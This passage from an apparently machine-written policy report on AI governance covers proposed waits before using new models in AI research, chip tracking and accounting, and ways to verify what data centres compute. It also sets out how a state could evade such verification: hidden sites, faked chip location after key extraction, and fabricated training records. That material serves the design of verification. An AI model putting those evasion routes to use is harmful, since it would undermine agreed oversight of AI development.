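The exemption for specific applications may be even harder to apply. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages, which officials could reasonably have considered a safe application. Yet Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given performance about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The transformer is the proposal's own example of a dangerous discovery, but had the agreement been in force, the research might have been legal until it was published, and by then a ban would have been useless.

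A numerical test would be clearer. Officials could, for instance, restrict any method that reduced training compute by more than a certain percentage. But nobody would know how much compute a method saved until somebody had developed and tested it. The ban would probably slow large, organized efforts to improve general-purpose AI, whose purpose is obvious, much more reliably than it would prevent unexpected discoveries.

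### A wait before each model helps build the next

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a milder restriction. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up, which amounts to differential technological development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines principles for legislation, including a speed limit on using AI to improve AI.

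Under this speed limit, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make it much longer. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Amodei would still allow some uses of AI in AI research, because companies have used models for years for routine jobs such as filtering data.

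Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment. It promises not to use a new frontier model during that time for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". This wording still allows the company to use the model for safety research or to fix security flaws.

The rule restricts a tool for a fixed time, so nobody has to decide which ideas are dangerous, and researchers may study whatever they like. But it would delay superintelligence only briefly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, and found that a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

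Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar results from the same group. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by six weeks while continuing its research, and Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These figures are uncertain, but they suggest that restricting the use of models in research gains more time than delaying a single training run.

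Amodei hoped that pacing could gain a year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would require waiting nearly six months, but Gould and Bostock's two results suggest that the delay grows less than proportionally. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland is more favourable and regards the trial as useful practice for a longer wait.

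The proposal also requires somebody to decide when a model has "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release a series of improvements, each too small to trigger the wait. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every improvement. Checking compliance would also require someone inside the company to see how staff use the newest model. Amodei proposes giving evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which would help, but the principles are for national legislation and would not bind a Chinese laboratory.

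### What to speed up

In their 2022 paper on differential technology development, Sandbrink and colleagues describe three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from another technology. Safety technologies make the dangerous technology itself less harmful, defensive technologies protect people from it, and substitutes, such as renewable energy in place of coal, provide similar benefits with less risk. Governments and research funders would choose which technology to bring forward relative to another, based on whether doing so reduces the total risk.

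This test is more useful than a general instruction to favour protective technologies, because officials would use it to assess pairs of technologies. In AI, a specialized drug-discovery model might substitute for a general-purpose one, which is roughly the assumption behind the MIRI exemptions. Officials would still have to forecast how two unfinished technologies will interact, and the transformer shows how easily such a forecast can go wrong.

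*My techno-optimism* (2023), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes an approach that relies less on officials. Defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", means speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. These include vaccines, air filters, more secure software, tools for spotting false information, and infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis. Many independent developers and donors would choose what to build, and they would prefer defences that people can use without a central authority deciding who deserves protection.

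A government could start funding defensive technologies tomorrow without a rival's agreement. But nobody would be responsible for noticing gaps, and faster progress on defence does not slow other research. Buterin seems to have accepted this, as he suggested in early 2025 that the world might need to cut available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency.

Another approach is to give defenders a new model before everyone else. Scher and colleagues warn that AI may be able to attack critical computer systems before anyone has used it to secure them, even if defence would win in the long run. To prevent this, a developer would give the model to the people who maintain important software so that they could find and repair flaws before the public release. The developer would usually choose the recipients, though a government could do so. Either could sensibly choose them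 by how many people depend on the systems they can repair.

The waiting period would fit well with this head start, since a model that cannot yet be used to improve its successors could be used to look for security flaws during those 60 to 90 days. But each recipient is another place the model could be stolen from, and organizations left off the list remain exposed. A head start also doesn't protect against a rival's model released without one.

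Public money could also pay for research on making AI safe. An agency would choose the projects, usually on the advice of other scientists, and should favour work that companies have little reason to fund or publish. Amodei argues that companies already copy one another's published safety methods, because responsible practices attract staff and customers. Companies are more likely to copy methods that also improve a product than methods that only slow it down, so public funding is most valuable for methods that only slow the product down.

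The agency would also have to judge whether a project would do more for safety than for capability. Safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. This made models better at following instructions, but also helped turn them into popular commercial products. Similar research might qualify for a public grant and also be illegal under the MIRI agreement. Governments that adopted both policies would need to give the two agencies the same definition of safety research.

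### Whether defences can keep up

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They want governments to reform institutions accordingly. If they are right, governments will usually have some time to prepare after a new ability appears and before it is widely used.

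Scher and colleagues consider resilience a noble but insufficient aim. Some attacks, such as those using biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and impossibly expensive to defend against. Superintelligence could also create new dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one such technology will be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

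They assert this more than they demonstrate it. Attackers face practical obstacles too. Someone with instructions for making a virus, for example, still has to grow it. But slow institutions are a weaker protection than they seem. A hospital that takes five years to adopt a useful AI system may take just as long to adopt a defence, while a criminal can act without waiting for approval. And if the adversary were an AI system that could outthink the defenders, better-prepared institutions might not help much.

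Some defences take much longer to develop than others. A programmer can often repair a software flaw within days. Scientists developed the first covid-19 vaccines at record speed, but it still took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorization in a Western country, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months. That could be enough time for many software repairs, but not for a new vaccine. Stockpiles, air filters and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine have to be ready beforehand.

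## Finding and counting the world's AI chips

Officials can enforce a limit on computing only on the chips they know about. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with nuclear material, and they check whether a state's declaration is both correct, meaning the declared material is what and where the state says it is, and complete, meaning the state has left nothing out. They can check correctness by visiting the declared sites, but counting material there would not have led them to Iraq's secret sites.

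*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides AI verification similarly. One part is checking what developers say they did with their chips. Another is making sure that nobody has hidden a data center or a large collection of chips scattered among many sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes searching for both data centers and chips, but relying mainly on chips, which come from very few factories. Secret data centers may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a search for one huge building could miss a project spread over ten smaller ones.

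### From the factory to the data center

Each step in making and selling an AI chip leaves a record that inspectors could compare with the next one.

| Step | Main companies | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Making the processor | TSMC | Silicon wafers used and working processors obtained |
| Making the memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks sold to each customer |
| Joining and testing the two | Mostly TSMC | Finished chips and their serial numbers |
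| Building servers | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo | Chips received, servers sold and buyers |
| Shipping | Freight companies | Export and import declarations |
| Installation | Data center owners | Inventory by location, type and serial number |

For example, an H100 contains five stacks of memory. If a packaging plant received five million stacks and reported making 900,000 H100s, it would have to account for enough memory to make another 100,000.

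According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't show which chips moved or where they are now.

The MIRI agreement would require monitoring of chips from the factory until they are installed at a declared site, a data center that a state has reported and opened to monitoring. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the technical body would have to approve each move. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, so that owners could not falsely report working chips as broken.

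Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that tracking of this kind could control new chips, leaving aside legal and commercial obstacles. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few plants that make the chips. Evading the controls with a secret factory is not yet realistic, because a plant that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build unnoticed.

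### Finding the chips that already exist

Companies have already installed millions of chips that nobody tracked in this way. In an appendix to their agreement, Scher and colleagues describe how each country would search its own territory for these chips while other governments checked that the search was honest.

Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to report it. Officials would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies. If a firm had bought 400 chips and reported only 250, inspectors would visit. Governments could also buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips to a monitored site and used them remotely.

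A large share of the world's AI chips should be easy to find. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The search would start with the largest clusters, which are the most dangerous and the easiest to see. The times below assume that chips compute with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding the cluster | Some of the most useful methods |
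|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Sales records, satellites, electricity records |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Sales records, satellites, electricity records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Interviews, purchase programs, sting operations |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Purchase programs, sting operations, watching the black market |

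Most of the deadlines for finding clusters fall just before a cluster of the given size could complete a banned training run. The largest clusters could finish one within hours, so Scher and colleagues want governments to locate them before the agreement takes effect. The proposal is inconsistent about the smallest clusters. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites, but the appendix allows two years just to find them all, which looks more realistic.

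#### Checking another country's search

A government that suspects a rival of cheating won't rely on the rival's own search, but it can look for heat and electricity use. Ten thousand H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 10 megawatts, which requires heavy electrical equipment and a lot of cooling, both visible from space. Some other industrial sites use as much power, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a data center.

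People are another source of information, since a large data center needs builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom could talk to an investigator or become a whistleblower. Baker and colleagues think governments could use interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work sooner than other methods. How well these would work is unclear, because it depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. The US Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, as Senator Warner's office announced in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

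A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Under the MIRI agreement, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, which is enough to follow up good leads but not to search at random.

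The approval rule for inspections is a serious weakness. The agreement's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues based the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, a rule under which neither country could block an inspection alone.

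### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how data centers become harder to recognize from the outside as they get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers or other large water-cooled equipment, and cooling towers are rare on buildings of that size. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled machines like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning.

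Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for an intelligence agency to examine individually. A site with 100 chips draws about 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much.

They conclude that searchers could find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them. If a state was trying to hide one, they can't rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure relies on a single study, in which software examining satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

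Running at half of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two days, and 100,000 would reach 10²⁶ in about 23 days. Satellites and electricity records alone are therefore not enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. They would be far more useful for a limit of 10²⁷, which a site with 10,000 H100s would take more than six years to reach.

Combining several methods improves the odds of finding a site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that each covers holes in the others. Suppose satellites, electricity records and whistleblowers would each miss a given site 30% of the time. If their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But a government that controls the power company and frightens potential whistleblowers can weaken two of these methods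 at once, so the real figure would be higher.

### Balancing the account

Failing to find a hidden site doesn't prove that there isn't one. For stronger evidence, officials would calculate:

unexplained chips = chips produced − chips located − chips retired

Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation, but theirs always has some error because material sticks to pipes and instruments are imperfect. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so their account could in principle balance exactly, but many of the records are incomplete or wrong.

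Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's stock in May 2026 at around 20 million H100-equivalents. An error of only 1% would leave 200,000 unexplained. At half of peak speed, they could perform

200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 10²⁰ FLOP a second.

If someone had gathered them in one place, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁶ in less than 12 days.

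The best public accounts of AI chips have errors well above 1%. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace much of the remainder, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to stay unexplained. A hidden cluster could therefore contain roughly a million H100-equivalents at most, provided the traced chips really are in their owners' hands. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the stock to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites and, unlike a government, could not order companies to answer.

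An honest counting error can involve as many chips as a secret project. In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its category for other owners, which had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Treaty officials who made the same mistake would search for chips that did not exist and might accuse someone of hiding them.

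The account would also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. Under the MIRI agreement, countries would update their registers at least every 90 days. If Broadcom kept shipping at its third-quarter rate, a register that was 90 days old could omit about 2 million H100-equivalents from this supplier alone.

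Retired chips matter less to the count for now. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that chips shipped in the last two years would make up most of the stock even if none ever wore out. That would change if a treaty capped production, because a growing share of the chips would then be old enough to fail.

Officials should also keep the count in actual chips rather than "H100-equivalents", which are a conversion. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, analysts usually divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. Changing the conversion would change the total by thousands of H100-equivalents even if the actual chips stayed the same.

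### Smuggled chips

Smuggling makes the record of where chips are inaccurate, even if every factory keeps perfect records. A smuggled chip may have a genuine serial number and a recorded buyer, but its recorded address is wrong, so officials who trusted the sales record would think they knew where it was.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is undocumented. The range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, over 6% of the world's stock, and a treaty's first inventory would have to narrow it a great deal.

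Server companies' sales records are one of the main checks on what chip owners report, but the people who handle the sales may be involved in smuggling. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Inspectors would therefore need to physically check the servers.

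If China joined an agreement, chip owners there would have to declare chips that had reached them in breach of US law. They would be more likely to declare them if the US and Chinese governments both promised that the owners could keep using the chips at a monitored site.

### Chips made in China

China's production adds relatively little to the world total. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* generously assumes that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, those chips would supply only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's output in 2026 and about 2% as much in 2027.

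These chips matter more to the count than the percentages suggest, because foreign governments cannot check them against the records of TSMC or Nvidia. If inspectors lost track of 1% of two million chips, the missing 20,000 could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two days, even if each were half as fast as an H100. An agreement would need to put inspectors in the factories of TSMC and of SMIC, the Chinese company that makes chips for Huawei. Inspectors would also need to check TSMC's records, since the Washington research institute CNAS (2025) reported that TSMC was under investigation for its part in making Huawei chips.

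Outsiders can at least see China's biggest sites. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee.

### Chips that report their location

Keeping the account up to date would take fewer inspectors if chips could report where they were. A trusted server at a known place would send a message to the chip, which would sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it. The server would then time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server can be at most

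distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2.

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore got a reply from a chip 10 milliseconds after contacting it, the chip would have to be within 1,500 kilometres, since the signal must travel there and back. That would rule out mainland China. A slow reply would prove much less, because the network might have caused the delay.

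If a chip doesn't respond to a location check, it may be broken, switched off or in the wrong country, and someone has to go and look. Scher and Thiergart also warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Today's chips would need a software update to report their location. Owners could refuse it, and Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist a determined government. They cite an estimate that much stronger on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. For now, location reporting would help more against smugglers than against a state hiding its own chips.

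The United States is close to passing a law on the subject, the Chip Security Act. The negotiated text of the annual defence bill includes the act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report from 9 December. At the time, both houses of Congress still had to vote on the bill.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, but the department could choose periodic inspections instead of location reporting. Rehman (2026), who quotes this version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman says visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections.

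The industry disagrees about whether location reporting is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the feature could also give hackers a new way into the systems that use the chips.

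The bill would be a one-sided basis for a treaty. It covers chips that leave the United States, so it would not help China count those in American data centers. An agreement between the two countries would need location reporting on both countries' chips, using servers that both trusted.

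## Checking what declared chips are used for

A location check can confirm that 10,000 chips are still where their owner declared them, but not what they are computing. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, even an inspector next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. The owner also has good reasons to limit what an inspector learns, because a data center may hold a company's model weights and algorithms, its customers' conversations and perhaps military work, all of which a rival government would want.

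Baker and colleagues divide verification at a declared site into three questions: whether the chips did the work the operator declared, whether that work followed the rules, and whether the chips did anything else. An operator who wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so good answers to two of the questions help little if inspectors cannot answer the third.

### Turning a goal into a checkable claim

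Nobody can inspect a data center for something as vague as "dangerous AI". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes both Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governments could turn goals like preventing dangerous AI into "concrete, checkable claims".

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop developing or widely using models whose risks nobody can manage. Baker and colleagues point out that each kind of violation would leave a trace. Further development would create a more capable model with a suspicious training history, and further use would create new outputs from the risky model. The two governments could therefore ask a data center to support a claim such as "from January to March, these 10,000 chips ran only the approved model with this digital fingerprint, and its weights did not change."

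*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, gives similar examples. An operator might claim that certain chips are running only inference, that the model on them has passed agreed tests, or that a training run is using agreed code and data.

Claims like these are narrower than the goal behind them. The January-to-March claim could be entirely true even if engineers were using an approved model to help design its successor. The governments would need a separate claim about how people used the model, which is harder to check.

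Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. For the January-to-March claim, oversight could mean auditors who examine the site's records and question its staff. Proof could mean mathematical evidence that the approved model produced particular outputs, and infrastructure could mean devices that record what enters and leaves the building. Auditors could start soonest, but they might see secrets, and they depend on what the operator shows them. Mathematical proof reveals the least, but a proof about 1,000 outputs doesn't show what the chips did for the rest of the day. Devices can record around the clock, provided both governments trust them.

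Existing rules in China, the European Union and the United States include audits but require developers to report on themselves. According to a United Nations brief, such reports cannot replace outside checks.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and identified six layers of verification. In principle, each layer, if complete, could check compliance by itself, including by searching for hidden sites.

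| Layer | What it measures | Who must trust the equipment | Readiness in 2025 | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Code and data inside each AI chip | Inspectors must trust the operator's chips | Versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them | Design flaws or sabotage |
| Off-chip network taps | Data moving between chips or servers | Both sides | The strongest versions need new hardware | Taps miss some traffic, or analysts cannot interpret it |
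| Off-chip analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Both sides | Simple sensors, but unsolved problems in the analysis | Forbidden work fits within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees choose to report | No special equipment | Could start soon | The few people who know stay loyal |
| Interviews of personnel | What employees reveal under questioning | No special equipment | Could start soon | Employees lie convincingly |
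| National intelligence activities | Intercepted messages, human sources and hacked systems | Each government trusts its own | Already under way | Good counterintelligence |

On-chip features would give the clearest view, because they work where the computing happens. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then keep a signed record of every job. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data, so neither sees the other's secrets. Recent Nvidia chips, including the H100, offer a version of this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it usable today for less sensitive work on a limited scale. Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

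Inspectors would be relying on the operator's own chips, and the operator might be able to break their security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification, and a state could do much more. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technology. Engineers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion at the prices that Baker and colleagues cite.

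Network taps are separate devices that copy data as it passes, so engineers could add them to existing data centers and design them purely for security. The best position is right beside the AI chip, where data moves at around a terabyte a second, but putting taps there would mean redesigning some of the industry's most advanced hardware. Taps are easier to install between servers, but there they miss whatever the chips inside a server send one another. Data moves between servers at about a tenth of the rate, which would still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so a tap could store only samples. Baker and colleagues considered it an unsolved problem to confirm from such data that a cluster had run only the declared program.

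Analog sensors help inspectors account for a site's chip-hours. A thousand chips provide 24,000 chip-hours a day. If inspectors could match 22,000 of them to declared work, the other 2,000 would be unexplained. In that time, H100s running at half their peak speed could perform about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP a day, or 10²⁴ in roughly nine months. Power readings alone rarely give such exact figures, because a chip may achieve anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the job and how it is programmed. An operator could also exaggerate how much computing the declared work required.

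The other three layers rely on people. A whistleblower program could let employees confidentially review some of their employer's declarations and meet inspectors regularly in person, making it harder for a government to silence them. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation, though third countries may find their conclusions hard to check.

#### Why the layers should fail independently

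If all the layers shared a weakness, such as reliance on one make of chip, a single successful attack could defeat the whole system. Layers with different weaknesses can also protect one another. For example, a government would need help from engineers to sabotage a chip design. A manufacturing specialist told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about any change to an existing design, and any of them might talk.

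The layers are only partly independent. Automation would simultaneously weaken all the layers that rely on people, since fewer people would know about a violation. Taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they record.

Baker and colleagues designed the system for violations that use thousands of chips for several months, and it can't reliably detect smaller ones. Two thousand H100s at half of peak speed would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, five times the MIRI limit. A state could therefore break the MIRI agreement with a run too small for some of these layers to detect.

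#### The research still needed

According to Baker and colleagues, the missing pieces include chips with much stronger security, a way to check that a manufactured chip matches its blueprint, suitable taps and sensors, software to analyse the data, and small computing clusters that both sides can guard. Until research on these makes substantial progress, they expect that states could get around all the technical layers.

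Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the mechanisms they surveyed needed years of research. One exception was a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. They thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded in 2025 that states could probably verify rules on data centers within a few years with a serious effort.

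Research on such processors received only $4.1 million in grants in 2024, less than the price of 140 H100s. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access, but this also gives the inspectors more opportunity to spy.

### Checking by recomputation

An inspector can check declared work by having a trusted machine do some of it again. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, proposes the following procedure:

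1. Taps on the cables observe everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. They send the inspector only hashes, short fingerprints from which nobody can practically reconstruct the data.
2. The operator keeps the full data and a list of the jobs that produced it. Any later change to the data would change its hash, so the operator cannot rewrite the record.
3. The inspector picks some of the hashes at random.
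4. The operator loads the matching data into computers in an isolated room at the data center. Each side supplies and trusts its own computer.
5. Both computers rerun the job, compare the result with the record and check whether the work was permitted.
6. The verdict leaves the room only if the two computers agree.

An operator who cannot produce data that matches a hash fails the check outright. But if a rerun gives a different result, investigators have to find out whether the operator lied or something malfunctioned.

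The inspector can learn a lot from a small sample. If a fraction p of the recorded segments is illicit and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 1% of segments are illicit, 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if only 0.1% are illicit, the inspector needs about 3,200 checks for similar confidence.

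These numbers do not depend on the size of the data center, but a large one can do more harm with 1% of its capacity. A site with 100,000 H100s could use that 1% to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days, so the inspector would have to finish the 300 checks by then, or about 13 a day. The operator would not gain by spreading the illicit work more thinly, because the run would take longer and face more checks. At 0.1% of capacity it would take about 230 days, and 13 checks a day would add up to roughly 3,000.

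#### What the 95% assumes

The formula applies only to recorded work, because an inspector cannot draw a segment that the operator never recorded. The taps therefore matter as much as the reruns. The operator must also commit to the record before the inspector chooses segments, and must be unable to predict the choice. The segments should contain similar amounts of computing, or a few very large ones could hide a lot of it.

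The formula also assumes that a rerun always exposes an illicit segment. If it did so only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of catching the operator. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might invent a training record that reproduces correctly even though the training never happened. Researchers have proposed defences, such as requiring the operator to use the training data in an unpredictable random order, but have done few experiments to test them.

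Checks must also accept honest records. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed for this reason, 300 checks would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol that reruns blocks of training or inference in a protected part of a computer and accepts small differences in the results. Many machines can share this work because each block can be checked separately. But a dishonest operator could use the permitted differences to hide information.

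Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that inspectors can usually require an exact match. In tests with several language models, inference gave identical results every time if the type of chip, the software and the number of requests processed together stayed the same. The exceptions were a few routines for compressed models, which added numbers in an order that varied unpredictably. The operator would have to record how many requests were processed together at each step, but would not have to slow down its service.

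Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted every bit of the calculations on four types of Nvidia chip, including the H100. An inspector could therefore check some results without owning any of the operator's chips. This is practical only for small samples. An expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating AI chips in software costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real ones. The experiments covered inference, so they do not show whether large training runs can be repeated as exactly.

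### Cryptographic proof

Zero-knowledge proofs could make the isolated room unnecessary. They prove mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing anything about the secret data. An article in Lawfare describes how a treaty between the United States and China could use them. One side would run agreed code on its private data, and the other would see only the result but could be certain that the right code had run on the right data.

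The Tsinghua University scholar Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The operator has to turn the whole calculation into mathematical statements and prove them, which takes far more computing than the calculation itself. This is practical for small calculations but demanding for large models. Cankaya treats such proofs as a backup plan until they mature.

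Proving only a random sample of the work would keep the amount of computing manageable for some purposes. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the job itself. If each answer took one chip one second, proving 300 randomly chosen answers would take 83 chip-hours, which any large data center could spare. But a segment of a training run might take 1,000 chip-hours, and proving 300 segments would occupy 100,000 chips for about four months. Cryptographic proof is therefore likely to become practical for inference well before it does for training.

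*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes reducing the computation needed for verification by checking only a fraction of a model's internal values. Checking one value at random would not work well, because discrepancies in its experiments usually appeared only in the later layers of the network. The method also assumes that the checker can consult the genuine weights, which an operator would not want to give a rival government.

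### Prototypes

Prototypes were under way by mid-2026. Amodo was building a recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, using network taps and a statistical method that tolerates small rounding differences. It was also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a computer's memory. The startup Lucid Computing was testing verification equipment on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, controlled the test plan and was to publish the results, including failures. This is sensible because the developers cannot choose easy tests or hide bad results. Amodo's article included no results from either project.

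Reported results are on a much smaller scale than a treaty would need. Cankaya's program reproduced a complete pass through a model with four billion weights, tiny by frontier standards. Cankaya and colleagues also designed a gateway to fingerprint all the traffic entering and leaving a data center, but had not yet built it. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at that speed, so engineers can probably close the gap. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

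### Spying and tampering

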